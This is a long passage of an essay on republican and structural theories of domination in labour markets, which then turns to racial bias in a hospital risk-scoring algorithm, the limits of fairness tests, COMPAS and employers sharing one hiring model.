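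The two examples lead to a dilemma. If the benevolent masters have no power to attack because they have not joined forces, then citizens who have not joined forces have no power to check the state, and the state dominates everyone. If those citizens do have the power to check the state, then the masters have the power to attack, and by the same reasoning any set of people who could combine against someone already dominates her. Simpson infers that republican freedom is impossible for anyone, including kings and generals. He would drop the demand for external control and say that freedom always depends partly on civic virtue, which is people's own resistance to the temptation to invade others.

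Lovett and Pettit reply that people who might combine do not always have the abilities of a team already. In a 2022 book, Lovett explained the difference with the idea of a latent team, whose members have solved the problem of coordinating or are about to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant hoping to use the toilet. The diners dominate him because any of them who tells him to leave can count on the staff and the other diners for support. The students do not dominate the professor, since a student who charged the lectern could not expect the class to follow.

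This answer works better than Simpson allows. His hardest case is a Dalit, a member of a group at the bottom of India's caste order, who draws water from a village well. He could fight off one attacker but not two. The villagers would once have attacked him for using the well, but they now reject caste. Simpson says the Dalit is still unfree because only the villagers' convictions have changed. But if one villager did want to attack, the others' refusal to help would be an external obstacle for that villager. The restraint looks internal only if we treat the village as a single agent, and the village is not organised as one.

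On this answer, however, whether a crowd is dangerous depends on what its members expect of one another, and those expectations come largely from shared norms about who deserves respect. The homeless man has reason to fear a room full of strangers because of his place in a social structure. Pettit and Lovett can still say that the diners, rather than the structure, dominate him, but they can't identify the diners as dominators without first describing the structure.

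### Someone to hold to account

The best argument for the agent-based account is practical. Suppose a warehouse worker's employer can dismiss her without giving a reason. On this account, the employer's power to do so makes her unfree, and a change such as a right to contest dismissal before an impartial tribunal would help. She knows whom to confront and what to ask for, and other people can check later whether the employer still has that power.

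Requiring a dominator also limits how many people can be accused of domination. Some structural critics count every owner of productive property as a dominator of every worker, because together the owners uphold a system in which most people have to work for someone. *Up Close and Personal* objects that the same reasoning applies to others who help uphold the system, such as a think tank employee who writes in defence of free markets, or a worker who is ready to enforce the property laws that oblige her to seek a wage. If all of them are dominators, calling the worker's boss a dominator no longer explains much about her relationship with him or her.

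The same paper argues that identifying only the boss as the dominator need not make anyone complacent about the system. Having to find an employer is bad because it puts people under an employer's power, so anyone who objects to that power has reason to oppose its causes, including the concentrated ownership of property. Lovett and Pettit likewise say that many people besides the dominator may share moral responsibility for domination. On this view, the dominator is responsible for the power he holds, and the others are responsible for helping to give it to him. Young made a similar distinction between the factory owner and the shopper, but she had more trouble saying when a participant had done wrong.

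### Pettit's position in 2026

*Domination and Subordination*, which Pettit wrote for a seminar at New York University in September 2026, is mainly a reply to the philosopher Niko Kolodny. In a 2023 book, Kolodny argued that republicans misdescribe their own examples. He thinks that in slavery and caste, people object to being inferior to another person, which he calls subordination. On his account, subordination can come from having less influence or esteem than others, even where nobody has power over anyone. It also requires people to register the difference, for instance when the stronger party uses the power or the weaker one shows fear. A state or company cannot subordinate anyone, because only individual human beings can rank as superiors.

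Pettit answers with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife Nora. If subordination were the whole problem, it would be solved once Torvald wished her entirely well and perhaps even regretted his power. Pettit thinks she would still need a change in the law. He also notes that Kolodny's view has the awkward consequence that a weaker person could end her subordination by refusing to submit, and might then be to blame if she did not. The argument still relies mainly on the example of the kindly slaveholder, and it is a good argument, because a theory would be poor if it implied that Nora should rely on Torvald's good nature or her own defiance.

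Pettit keeps the definition of domination and still requires a dominator. He restates the answer to the coalition problem by separating two kinds of possibility. If it is possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with someone, that agent dominates her now, however unlikely it is to act. If it is only possible *that* such an agent will come into being, the danger matters only as far as it is probable. Hostile racists in a café dominate a customer who walks in if each knows that the others would back him up, but not yet if they are unaware of one another's hostility.

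The larger change is that Pettit now treats some teams as lasting agents. In 2019 Lovett and Pettit held that a team has at most an "episodic will", which exists only while its members' purposes happen to converge. Pettit now distinguishes collective agents that make plans from those that only carry out plans they already have. A local council can work out what to do about almost any danger to the public, while the lifeguards it hires have ready plans for a few emergencies, such as a swimmer with cramp. Both count as agents and can dominate people. Lifeguards with unlimited power to decide who may swim, for example, would dominate everyone on the beach.

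This lets Pettit describe the people who check the state as having ready plans for voting, protesting and going to court, but none for singling out a fellow citizen. Kolodny objects that they could still harm her by letting the state do it unchecked. Pettit replies that drivers who all follow the rules of the road have no joint plan for abandoning those rules, and still less for attacking cyclists. The reply is weaker for elections, where a majority can use an ordinary procedure to choose a government that has promised to target a minority. In that case, Pettit has to rely on independent courts and constitutional limits.

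The paper also addresses structural injustice, even though the theory requires a dominator. Pettit agrees with Kolodny that an injustice is always a complaint against some agent, but he denies that this agent must have caused it. If new technology makes people's hard-earned skills worthless without anyone intending it, they can still complain to the state, which can help them even if it was only a bystander. Pettit warns against turning every such complaint into an accusation, because politics should be more concerned with rebuilding institutions than with censuring wrongdoers.

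Sandy would then have a complaint against the public authorities over the shortage of affordable housing, whether or not her landlords dominated her. This helps the agent-based account, but it weakens the claim that people can use the theory to identify whom to hold to account, since the agent they should turn to for help may not be the one who wronged them. This approach also works best where a single state has the authority and the means to act. A seamstress may live under a government that cannot afford factory inspections, while the retailers that set her employer's prices answer to governments on other continents.

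## The case for structural domination, 2013 to 2026

Suppose the mall closes and Sandy loses her job as a sales clerk. She has two children and no savings, and she applies for work all over the city. No employer has hired her, so nobody can give her orders or threaten to dismiss her. On Pettit and Lovett's agent-based account, nobody dominates her, even though she is in serious trouble.

Since 2013, several political theorists have argued that she is already unfree. Many belong to radical republicanism, a movement that joins the republican idea of freedom to the socialist criticism of capitalism. They disagree about what dominates her. Some say it is everyone who owns productive property, others the market as a whole, and others employers backed by the state. Still others point to norms and laws that give some people a lower standing than others.

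### Why a withheld job offer is not interference

Tom O'Shea explains in *Are Workers Dominated?* (2019) that Pettit's verdict on Sandy follows from his definition of interference. An employer who offers her a job adds to her options. If he decides not to offer it, she still has the options she had before, so he has not interfered with her, however arbitrary his reasons. Pettit also requires a dominator to know of his power, and most employers in the city have never heard of Sandy.

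Pettit allows some exceptions. A pharmacist who refuses without good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine does interfere, because the refusal leaves the patient worse off than people normally expect to be. He also accepts that employers dominate workers who sign contracts under the "spectre of destitution", as people might in a town with a single employer and no unemployment benefit.

O'Shea objects that this standard depends on what local people regard as normal, and that they rarely agree about what is normal at work. In the 2014 film *Two Days, One Night*, a manager insists to a worker that not renewing a man's contract is different from laying him off. The worker says it is the same thing. Employers also influence what people see as normal. If everyone gets used to losing shifts at an hour's notice, a manager who cancels one no longer leaves anybody worse off than normal. His power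 would then stop counting as domination because employers had used it so widely.

This is a serious problem for Pettit's definition of interference. But it doesn't settle who dominates Sandy, since she can apply to dozens of employers and none of them controls whether she finds work.

### Gourevitch and the many masters

The political theorist Alex Gourevitch took his case for structural domination from the labor republicans, a nineteenth-century workers' movement in the United States. A writer in the *Journal of United Labor* complained that "the worker cannot produce without giving himself a boss, or master" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

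Gourevitch developed this complaint into an argument in a 2013 article. Sandy owns no land, tools or capital, so she can't produce anything on her own account, and she can't steal or rely on charity. Some people in her position may become owners, but not all of them can. She therefore has no reasonable alternative to working for somebody. She can turn down any particular employer but not every employer, and Gourevitch calls this condition structural domination. When she signs a contract, her boss will gain power over much of her working day and become her personal master as well.

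On this account, the owners of productive property, whom Gourevitch calls Sandy's "many masters", now dominate her. They need only intend to defend the unequal ownership of that property, which they do when they support the laws that protect it. They need not have her in mind. Gourevitch compares this to Roman slavery, in which a slave was subject both to his owner and to the citizens who upheld the law of slavery and caught runaways.

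The labor republicans hoped to end this condition through cooperatives, in which workers would control the productive assets. Gourevitch also wants workers to have that control. He doubts that a basic income would be enough, because it would make leaving a company easier without giving workers a say in how it is run.

Supporters of the facilitation view can instead explain much of this by saying, with *Up Close and Personal*, that the owners only help to give Sandy's next boss power over her, and that only the boss will dominate her. Gourevitch's own remedy, the cooperative, gives this reply some support. Its members still have to work for a living, so his objection must be to working under a master rather than to having to work.

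The facilitation view has more difficulty with timing, however. Sandy cannot reasonably refuse to enter a relationship in which someone will dominate her. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, no particular dominator can explain this lack of freedom, because she does not yet have one. Pettit would say she is only at risk of domination, but "risk" understates something that will happen to nearly everyone in her position and that she must seek out.

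### What counts as a reasonable alternative

Gourevitch says little about what makes an alternative reasonable, though much depends on it. O'Shea asks about a worker who could raise the money to become self-employed but might later go bankrupt, and about one whose wealthy spouse could pay for a career break whenever she tired of her job. It is unclear whether either has to work for an employer in Gourevitch's sense.

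O'Shea would drop the test and ask what other people can take away or withhold. In his definition, a set of agents structurally dominates someone to the extent that their relative positions let them arbitrarily determine whether she can function as an equal citizen. To do that, she needs material goods such as food, housing and medical care, the means to mix with others without shame, and a real chance to take part in politics. Employers can dominate a worker by agreeing to blacklist union organisers, but they can also do so without coordinating. If Sandy's rent and social standing depend on at least one of them hiring her, she is at the mercy of their separate decisions and must meet any demand they all happen to make, such as working every weekend.

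This definition also has a sensible limit. A rich lawyer who flatters her firm's partners in the hope of promotion may be in an unhealthy position, but the partners do not dominate her in O'Shea's sense, because she can live as an equal citizen without the promotion. If the state guaranteed people the goods they need to be equal citizens, with or without a job, even the only employer in town could not dominate them.

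Alexander Bryan's *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* (2022) makes Gourevitch's test more precise with an idea from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. An alternative to a job is unacceptable if it is both worse than the job and very bad in itself. A lawyer whose second-best offer comes from a slightly duller firm is therefore not forced to take the best one. Cohen compared options by their expected utility, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. Bryan also considers the philosopher Serena Olsaretti's suggestion that an option is unacceptable if it means sacrificing a basic need. If Sandy could earn well as a self-employed driver but would have to go without medical care, the option might have a good expected utility and still fail Olsaretti's test.

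But a government could pass a test this clear without giving workers control of the economy. The political theorist Robert Taylor proposes strong competition policy and capital grants, so that anyone can leave a bad employer or start a firm. Others propose a basic income, and Alan Thomas wants the state to be an employer of last resort. Bryan accepts that such policies could give Sandy reasonable alternatives, but denies they would always free her from capitalists' power.

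Suppose she uses a capital grant to develop an app with a friend. She has no boss, but Apple and Google decide whether to carry the app, how prominently to display it and what share of the revenue to keep. Cities can be in a similar position. In 2017, Amazon received bids from 238 places for its second headquarters, and their offers included billions of dollars in tax incentives and infrastructure, an exclusive airport lounge and renamed streets. Cohen had already noticed that owning some equipment may not make people independent. A garment worker who must bring her own sewing machine to the job owns a means of production, but she can earn a living with it only on her employer's terms.

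Bryan therefore adds what he calls the independent production criterion. It concerns how far a person relies on the cooperation or permission of others to meet her needs by working, and how far she can force them to take account of her interests in their decisions and the terms they set. Nearly everyone in a modern economy relies on other people, which is harmless in itself but becomes domination when those people are free to ignore the interests of the person who relies on them.

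Bryan thinks a society would have to redistribute economic power or bring major platforms and investment under democratic control to end this kind of domination. Regulators can forbid particular abuses, but they usually leave a company free to change its fees. Basic income pilots that pay around $6,000 a year might cover a household's groceries but not its rent and heating as well. He finds public employment more promising if it comes with wider changes in who controls investment.

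Bryan's account explains why Sandy might still be dependent after she stops looking for a job, which neither Pettit's nor Gourevitch's does well. But he doesn't say exactly which constraints on other people's decisions would be enough. A restaurant owner relies on customers who may stop coming for any reason, and it seems wrong to say that they dominate her. Bryan could reply that she has thousands of customers, while an app developer has only two important stores. That is a good reply, but it makes concentrated power the main problem, which Pettit also worries about.

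### Roberts and the power of the market

Gourevitch thinks the agent-based account finds too few dominators. *Up Close and Personal* also discusses the opposite complaint, that the account finds too many, because employers have too little choice to count as masters. A shop owner might want to hire Sandy at a decent wage, but if a chain across the road pays less, the owner may have to match the chain's wages or close.

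The political theorist William Clare Roberts found this idea in Marx. His book *Marx's Inferno* (2017) reads *Capital* as a contribution to the republican theory of freedom. In the Truthout interview *Dismantling Domination*, he says Marx found it inadequate to see the capitalist as a monopolist with the government as his enforcer, as earlier radicals had. Capitalists, like workers, depend on the market and must act as they do or lose their place to more effective rivals. Everyone's livelihood depends on the decisions of many others, which nobody can predict or control. Roberts calls this "all-round social domination".

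Market pressure can resemble a master's power. A slave may have his own ideas about how to do his work, but he has to follow his owner's will. Similarly, a baker may believe that her town needs cheap plain bread, but if only cakes are profitable, she has to make cakes or lose the bakery. Like the slave, she has no way to contest this. She could invent a better loaf and take customers from her rivals, but she would still be competing in the market and would put them under the same pressure.

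If Roberts is right, handing a firm over to its workers would not free them, because a cooperative has to match the same market prices as other firms. To end this domination, people would presumably have to stop depending on the market for their livelihood. That is a much larger change than Gourevitch's cooperatives, and accepting the diagnosis doesn't settle what should replace the market.

In his review of *Marx's Inferno*, which shares the book's title, Ben Burgis reads Marx differently. He says that market dynamics produce capitalism only when combined with a workforce that has no property and is willing to sell its labour. This matters for Sandy because, if the shop fails, its owner may have a building to sell, while Sandy has only her labour. Roberts says that impersonal domination changes the other forms of domination people experience, so he does not have to treat the two women as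 equals. But they differ because of what each owns, which is Gourevitch's starting point.

Roberts is also the most vulnerable of these theorists to the over-generalization problem, which some philosophers call the problem of "cheap domination". A film star and a pensioner whose fund owns shares both depend on decisions they can't control, so the theory would count them as dominated. A theory can reasonably find that everyone in a particular society is dominated, since a dictator can dominate a whole country. The objection succeeds only if the theory implies that people could never live without being dominated. Roberts therefore needs to show that a large economy could work without making people depend on decisions outside their control. Replacing the market with a planning office might only make them depend on the planners' decisions instead.

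Some Marxists doubt that republican ideas belong in this discussion. *Spurious radicalism* (*Capital & Class*, February 2026) criticises radical republicans for trying to assimilate Marx's critique of political economy. The two traditions do fit together awkwardly. Republicans object to living at the mercy of another person's will, but if Roberts has read Marx correctly, the pressure on Sandy and the shop owner does not come from anybody's will. Calling that pressure domination is still possible, but it gives the word a different meaning from the one it had when Pettit applied it to the kindly slaveholder.

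### Vrousalis and the third party

In *The Capitalist Cage* (2020), the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis accepts that markets constrain owners but denies that this stops them from being dominators, just as prison guards are still guards even though they have to follow the prison's rules. He also rejects the claim that structures themselves dominate, because he thinks people who make it confuse the conditions that make domination possible with the agents who dominate.

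He explains the role of structure with an invented case. A man finds a woman in a pit. He could easily help her out, but he demands an extortionate price. He dominates her, although he would have done the same to a man and could just as easily have fallen in himself. Now suppose someone else goes around pushing only women into pits. The man makes the same demand, but the domination has become structural because a third party has made women as a group available to him.

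Vrousalis calls the third party a regulator. It can be a person, a role or a norm that people have absorbed. It must uphold the relationship in a way that expresses it, not merely cause it to continue. If someone tripped over a wire and accidentally caused a feminist leader's death, this might help patriarchy survive, but that person would not be a regulator, because a clumsy accident does not express patriarchy.

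Under capitalism, capitalists dominate workers, and the main regulator is the state, which enforces property and contracts. Vrousalis illustrates the wrong with a cook who may work only for the money or, if she is lucky enough to have a decent employer, because she values cooking. But she can cook for that reason only while it makes her employer a profit, so even then her work depends on his permission. Vrousalis compares her to a woman with a feminist husband in a patriarchal society. He adds that such a society also dominates unmarried women, whose choices it limits in the same way. By the same reasoning, capitalists already dominate Sandy, even though none has hired her.

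But capitalists do not meet to decide how to treat workers, so Vrousalis has to explain how they can hold power as a group. He imagines a prison with 990 prisoners and ten guards. A few prisoners become guards by squeezing through gaps in their cells, but the guards remain about one per cent of the population without anyone planning it. If the prison closed, all thousand people would be free, but the guards would be worse off. Each guard therefore has his own reason to keep order. A guard may even do his part while wrongly expecting a colleague to neglect hers. The guards have power over the prisoners without needing to share an intention to keep the prison going.

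Vrousalis then supposes that everyone in the prison elects a warden to improve their lives. The guards and prisoners have chosen the warden together, but they still haven't decided to have a prison. He thinks liberal capitalism is similar, in that voters jointly choose governments while the division between owners and workers continues without anyone having to choose it.

The prison is a good reply to anyone who thinks that collective power always requires a plan, but it is less clear that Pettit and Lovett need to disagree. Vrousalis assumes that the guards are able and willing to enforce their common interest, and that they all know this about one another. They may watch each other and punish those who slack. This makes them sound much like one of Lovett's latent teams, such as the restaurant diners who could count on one another's support. If employers were like this, the agent-based account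 could count them as dominators too. Vrousalis says that exactly how the guards deal with slackers does not matter for his argument, but it matters a great deal in the labour market, because employers also compete for workers, and one who offers Sandy better pay than his rivals may have no other employer to punish him.

He could instead say that people can have power without acting on anyone. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) argues that some agents have structural power, which does not work only through their intentional actions. The political scientist Brian Barry had argued that getting what one wants without intervening is no evidence of power. For Sandy, the question is whether an owner has power when applicants lower their demands before he has said anything, or is only lucky that so many people need work. It looks like luck if he would get the same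 result whatever he did or wanted, but "power" is the better word if applicants are guessing what he wants and adjusting to it.

Vrousalis thinks this domination could end without abolishing markets, because their use in showing which goods are scarce can be separated from their use in deciding who gets what. The political theorist Joseph Carens described an economy in which firms still seek profits but taxes make everyone's final income equal. If a boss in this economy tells the cook to use mushrooms instead of tomatoes in an omelette, she learns that tomatoes are scarcer and that using them would waste resources. Under capitalism, she would learn from the same order that she might lose her job if she used them. This is a clear answer to Roberts, because people in Carens's economy would respond to prices without depending on anyone's profit for their living. However, it relies on people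 working hard for moral reasons when they can't keep the extra money.

Vrousalis's definition is very broad in another way. A highly paid surgeon at a profitable private hospital can work there only with its owners' permission, so by this definition they dominate her as well as the hospital's cleaners. That may be true, but the definition does not explain why the cleaners have so much more to fear.

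### Gädeke's mugger

Dorothea Gädeke's *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020) begins with a man in a park who points a gun at someone and demands her valuables. Pettit says that the mugger dominates her, since she is at his mercy. But for Pettit, domination depends on what someone could do, and the mugger could have pointed the gun at anyone nearby. If he dominates everyone within range, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him, the concept is far too broad, but if he dominates only the person he threatens, it adds little to the idea of interference. Pettit's requirement that the mugger be aware of his potential victims reduces the number of people he dominates but doesn't remove the dilemma.

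This is another form of the over-generalization problem, and it affects Pettit's own theory, because strong people could overpower weaker ones and carers could hurt the people they look after. To solve it, Gädeke distinguishes two kinds of capacity to interfere. An opportunistic capacity depends on chance circumstances, such as an empty park. A robust capacity lasts when circumstances change, because norms and practices support it.

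In a society of equals, the mugger's power would end when the police arrived, so he would be dangerous but would not dominate anyone. In a sexist society where people tolerate the mugging of women, and men who do it generally go unchallenged, he dominates the women he has noticed. He could shoot men too, but he does not dominate them, because other people would make sure that he was punished. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds the case of a man who has just escaped from slavery and robs an elderly slaveholder. He briefly has the slaveholder in his power, but it would be absurd to call him the dominator.

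Gädeke uses "interpersonal domination" for a particular person's robust power over another. It always involves "peripheral agents", people who sustain the supporting norms without having that power themselves. She also describes "systemic domination", which someone can suffer even when no particular dominator is present. A woman in the sexist society might work at a helpdesk for women, live in a women's community and avoid relationships with men. The same norms would still define what she is and how she should behave, and she would have no say in them.

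Pettit would say that this woman is only at risk of domination. Gädeke replies that people already deny her the standing of someone whose voice counts, and that Pettit himself treats this loss of standing as the special evil of domination. This is a good argument against the facilitation view because it uses Pettit's own reasons. It also fairly successfully avoids treating all social rules as domination. Gädeke does not count the rules of a language as domination, even though no speaker chose them, because they do not usually empower some speakers at the expense of others and anyone can help to change them.

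A difficulty for Gädeke's view is that it implies nobody dominates the victim of an ordinary mugger in a fair society, even while she faces a loaded gun. Gädeke says the mugger limits the victim's freedom of choice but not her status as a free person, which the police and courts will uphold. She thinks the distinction is necessary because a theory that treated every robbery alike could not explain what racism and sexism add. That is true, but a theorist could recognise two kinds of domination and still say which is worse. Gädeke considers this compromise and rejects it, mainly because she thinks it would make freedom from domination look like a low probability of interference.

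Hasan goes further and claims that only institutions dominate, so that labour law, for example, dominates the worker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks the facilitation view leaves no essential difference between a slaveholder and a bandit, since both have uncontrolled power over someone, and whether they use the law or a gun is a detail. Gädeke can explain the difference without denying that the slaveholder dominates. Because Hasan does deny this, his view makes it hard to explain why a slave should have a special complaint against his own master.

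Gädeke and Hasan both want remedies that change people's standing, not only punish wrongdoers. Gädeke wants institutions that restructure social relations as relations between equals. In *Who Should Fight Domination?* (2021), she warns that people who overlook structure may reproduce domination while trying to fight it. Her account applies less clearly to Sandy. If employers regard single mothers as unreliable, or people despise the unemployed, Sandy suffers systemic domination. If everyone respects her and there is too little work, it is uncertain whether she is dominated at all. Hasan would look to the labour law that applies to her, whatever anyone thinks of her.

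### How structures persist

The philosopher Lillian Cicerchia agrees with Pettit's critics that his principle covers too little, because a society can produce structural domination without anyone intending it. But she argues that a theory of structural domination must still involve agents, because without them it may be unable to explain the social processes that keep the structure going. In her account, incentives at work and in the labour market lead people to create arrangements intentionally. These arrangements have dominating effects that nobody intended, and people's positions then influence what they intend next.

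A supermarket manager whose bonus depends on wage costs, for example, might hire only part-time staff and change their shifts every week to save money. If most supermarkets do the same, people like Sandy can't find steady hours or combine two jobs, so they try harder to please whoever employs them. Other managers then find it easier to recruit on the same terms, and a manager who offered fixed shifts would have higher costs than her rivals.

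This argument is most damaging to Hasan's claim, because a labour law lasts only if people maintain it. Roberts has a partial answer, since competition explains why owners who behave differently tend to disappear. Gädeke largely agrees with Cicerchia. She says the system has no power apart from the people who act within it, and that peripheral agents reproduce its norms in their daily lives, but she says less about why they continue to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives one reason in discussing racial segregation in the American South, which ordinary white people maintained because they thought it served their material or symbolic interests.

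Cicerchia's argument shows that agents must be part of the explanation, but not that they must be the dominators. The supermarket manager and a customer who always chooses the cheapest shop both help create the conditions Sandy faces, but it would be odd to call the customer Sandy's master. So a supporter of the facilitation view could accept Cicerchia's account of how structures persist and still hold that only Sandy's future boss will dominate her.

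### One jobseeker on five accounts

Applied to Sandy while she is still looking for work, in a city with many employers and some public support, the accounts give these results:

| Account | Who or what dominates her now | What makes it domination | What would end or prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-based: Pettit and Lovett | Nobody yet, though a future boss may | A boss could interfere with her choices without adequate control | Protection against arbitrary dismissal, and easy exit through other jobs or a basic income |
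| Property: Gourevitch, revised by Bryan | The owners of productive property | She has to work for one of them, or needs their uncontrolled cooperation to earn a living | Workers' control of productive assets, and for Bryan also democratic control of major platforms and investment |
| Market: Roberts | The market, which dominates employers too | Her livelihood depends on decisions that nobody controls | Presumably, an economy in which people's livelihoods do not depend on the market |
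| Three-part relation: Vrousalis | Capitalists, with the state as the main regulator | She can do worthwhile work only if it makes them a profit | Markets that show what is scarce but do not determine people's incomes |
| Unequal status: Gädeke and Hasan | For Gädeke, no particular person, but she suffers systemic domination if norms give her a lower standing; for Hasan, labour law | She lacks equal standing under norms or laws | Institutions and norms that give her equal standing |

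## Automated decisions in health care, hiring and public services, 2019 to 2026

Philosophers invented the cases of Sandy, the kindly slaveholder and the man at the pit, so they could specify what everyone knew and intended. Real decision systems are harder to judge because their owners usually keep the details secret. In 2019 researchers obtained the details of a program that helped American hospitals decide which patients should get extra care.

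### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

Many American hospitals offer "high-risk care management" to patients with several serious illnesses. These patients get dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating treatment. This care is expensive, so hospitals use software to find the people most likely to benefit. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used tools.

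The researchers had records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. They could see the software's inputs, the scores it produced and how ill the patients were. The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who could enrol them.

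At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. To see how this affected places in the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

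These figures describe the make-up of the group selected for help: 17.7 percent of it was Black, and more than 46 percent should have been. Himmelreich and Lim misread them as the percentages of all Black patients who got help and who should have. The cut-off left room for only about 3 percent of all patients.

The software used age, sex, insurance, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. The hospital treated a high forecast as a sign of high need. The forecasts were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,801 less a year. They had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Because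 the software correctly predicted that the health system would spend less on them, the hospital offered them less help.

Obermeyer and colleagues did not establish why spending differed. Every patient in the study had insurance, but some may have lived far from a clinic or been unable to get time off work. Doctors may also have treated Black patients differently, or Black patients may have trusted them less. In a trial the researchers cite, Black patients were more likely to take up recommended preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor.

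This looks like Young's structural injustice, since a large group lost out through ordinary practices that nobody designed to harm them. But the developer chose what the software would predict. The researchers trained new models in the same way to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted active chronic conditions. The second figure is well below the 46.5 percent in the earlier simulation, partly because the simulation used patients' actual health, which nobody can know in advance. Still, changing the target nearly doubled the Black share and required only data the researchers already had.

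The developer could have done better, but its choice followed the standard of its industry. The programme was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used tools, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. If the hospital had chosen patients at random within each band of scores, keeping each band's enrollment rate the same, the figure would have been 18.3 percent. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9 percent. Even when a software company says that the customer makes the final decision, as SafeRent did of its tenant scores, the customer may still mostly follow the score.

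### What fairness tests can find

Computer scientists have devised many statistical tests of fairness, most of which compare a model's outputs or errors across groups. Himmelreich and Lim argue that passing these tests is not enough for justice, for two reasons. First, fairness means treating like cases alike, but in an unjust society it is hard to tell which cases are alike. If one job applicant has weaker qualifications than another, the difference may reflect her ability or the schools she could attend. Second, a rule that treats like cases alike can still preserve an injustice. A university that admits everyone above a set test score applies the same standard to all, including applicants whose schools never prepared them for the test.

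The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related argument in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022), using a variation on Sandy's story. Mandy, a low-paid single mother, lives in a city where a technology company's well-paid staff have driven up housing prices. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and raise the rent. Under public pressure, the company offers low-interest loans and makes its loan software satisfy a test of equal opportunity. Mandy gets the largest loan available, and the company announces that it has put social justice into practice. But her wages and the rents have not changed, so she will probably end up deep in debt.

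Kasirzadeh concludes that most fairness tests examine how a model distributes something, such as loans or errors, and miss the power relations that make people need a loan. This is a sound reply to the company's boast but a weaker argument against the test itself, because a test of whether a lender treats applicants equally is not meant to lower rents. Kasirzadeh would keep these tests as a complement to structural reform.

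The broader claim that tests on outputs miss the structure is only partly right, as the hospital study shows. The software looked fair when the researchers compared its scores with spending, but plainly unfair when they compared them with health. Both were tests of outputs, and the second exposed the problem. But to see that the second test was needed, someone had to suspect that spending was a poor guide to how ill patients were. The test also couldn't explain why spending differed, and the unequal access to care would remain even if every hospital replaced the software.

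Sometimes changing the test does not help. In 2016 ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk about twice as often as White ones. The program's defenders replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true at the same time.

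Suppose a program labels 60 of the 100 people in one group high risk, and 20 of the 100 in another. In both groups, 75 percent of those labelled high risk reoffend, and so do 25 percent of the others, so the label means the same in each group. But among the people who do not reoffend, the program wrongly labels 15 of 45 in the first group, or a third, and 5 of 65 in the second, or about 8 percent. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, no program can in general give the label the same meaning in both groups and also wrongly label the same share of those who do not reoffend. Choosing between these two standards is a moral decision, and neither choice explains why the rates differ or how far they reflect where the police look for crime.

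Some computer scientists have tried to bring such causes into the analysis. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, recommend models that represent how one circumstance leads to another. For example, a single parent who wins a scholarship may be able to work fewer hours, get better grades and so enter law school. A test based only on who received scholarships would miss these effects. Kusner and Loftus admit that many different causal models can fit the same data, so researchers need experiments and knowledge from outside the data to choose between them. They also warn that when ethnicity influences nearly every variable in a model, an algorithmic solution may only hide the faults of a system that needs fundamental change. Their work suggests that the limits Kasirzadeh describes apply to the usual tests, and that other statistical methods can take some account of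 structure.

### Is software part of the social structure?

Himmelreich and Lim leave open whether AI operates within a social structure or is part of it. The philosopher Iason Gabriel had argued for the second view. John Rawls thought justice is mainly about a society's "basic structure", the major institutions that distribute rights and advantages. Gabriel says this structure is best understood as a combination of socio-technical systems. If so, AI raises questions of justice in its own right, just as the tax system does.

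At least some software clearly belongs to the social structure. A scoring method that most hospitals use is part of that structure because it limits a patient's options wherever she goes, unlike a program that one clinic tries for a month. In the hospital case, the industry's habit of measuring need by cost was more structural than the program itself, because a hospital that switched to a rival product would probably have bought another program that predicted cost.

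Balch (2024), in *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, treats developing and using algorithms as a social institution, and thinks it is unjust because economic power dominates it. The largest technology companies have the money, staff and hardware, and they influence both governments and research. Making individual models fairer therefore does not solve the main problem.

The hospital study gives this view only limited support. Predicting cost suited organisations that had to pay for care, but non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies built similar tools, so the profit motive cannot be the whole explanation. Changing one model's target also made a large difference without a change of ownership.

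Calling software part of the structure can also be misleading, because it may make the software seem as hard to change as a motorway. A developer can change what a model predicts far more easily than a city can move its homes. The software may be structural for the patient, who can't avoid it, and still be an ordinary product decision for the company that sells it.

### When employers share a model

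Software can also harm people when many organisations rely on the same model. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued that an arbitrary rejection by one employer may not be a serious wrong, since the applicant can try elsewhere. They considered it serious when the same arbitrary rule shuts her out of a large share of opportunities.

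Suppose a well-qualified candidate applies to five employers, and each has a 30 percent chance of wrongly rejecting her. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five reject her is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent. If all five follow the recommendation of the same model, they all make the same decision, and the probability that all five reject her is 30 percent. Among 1,000 such candidates, all five employers would reject about two in the first case and about 300 in the second.

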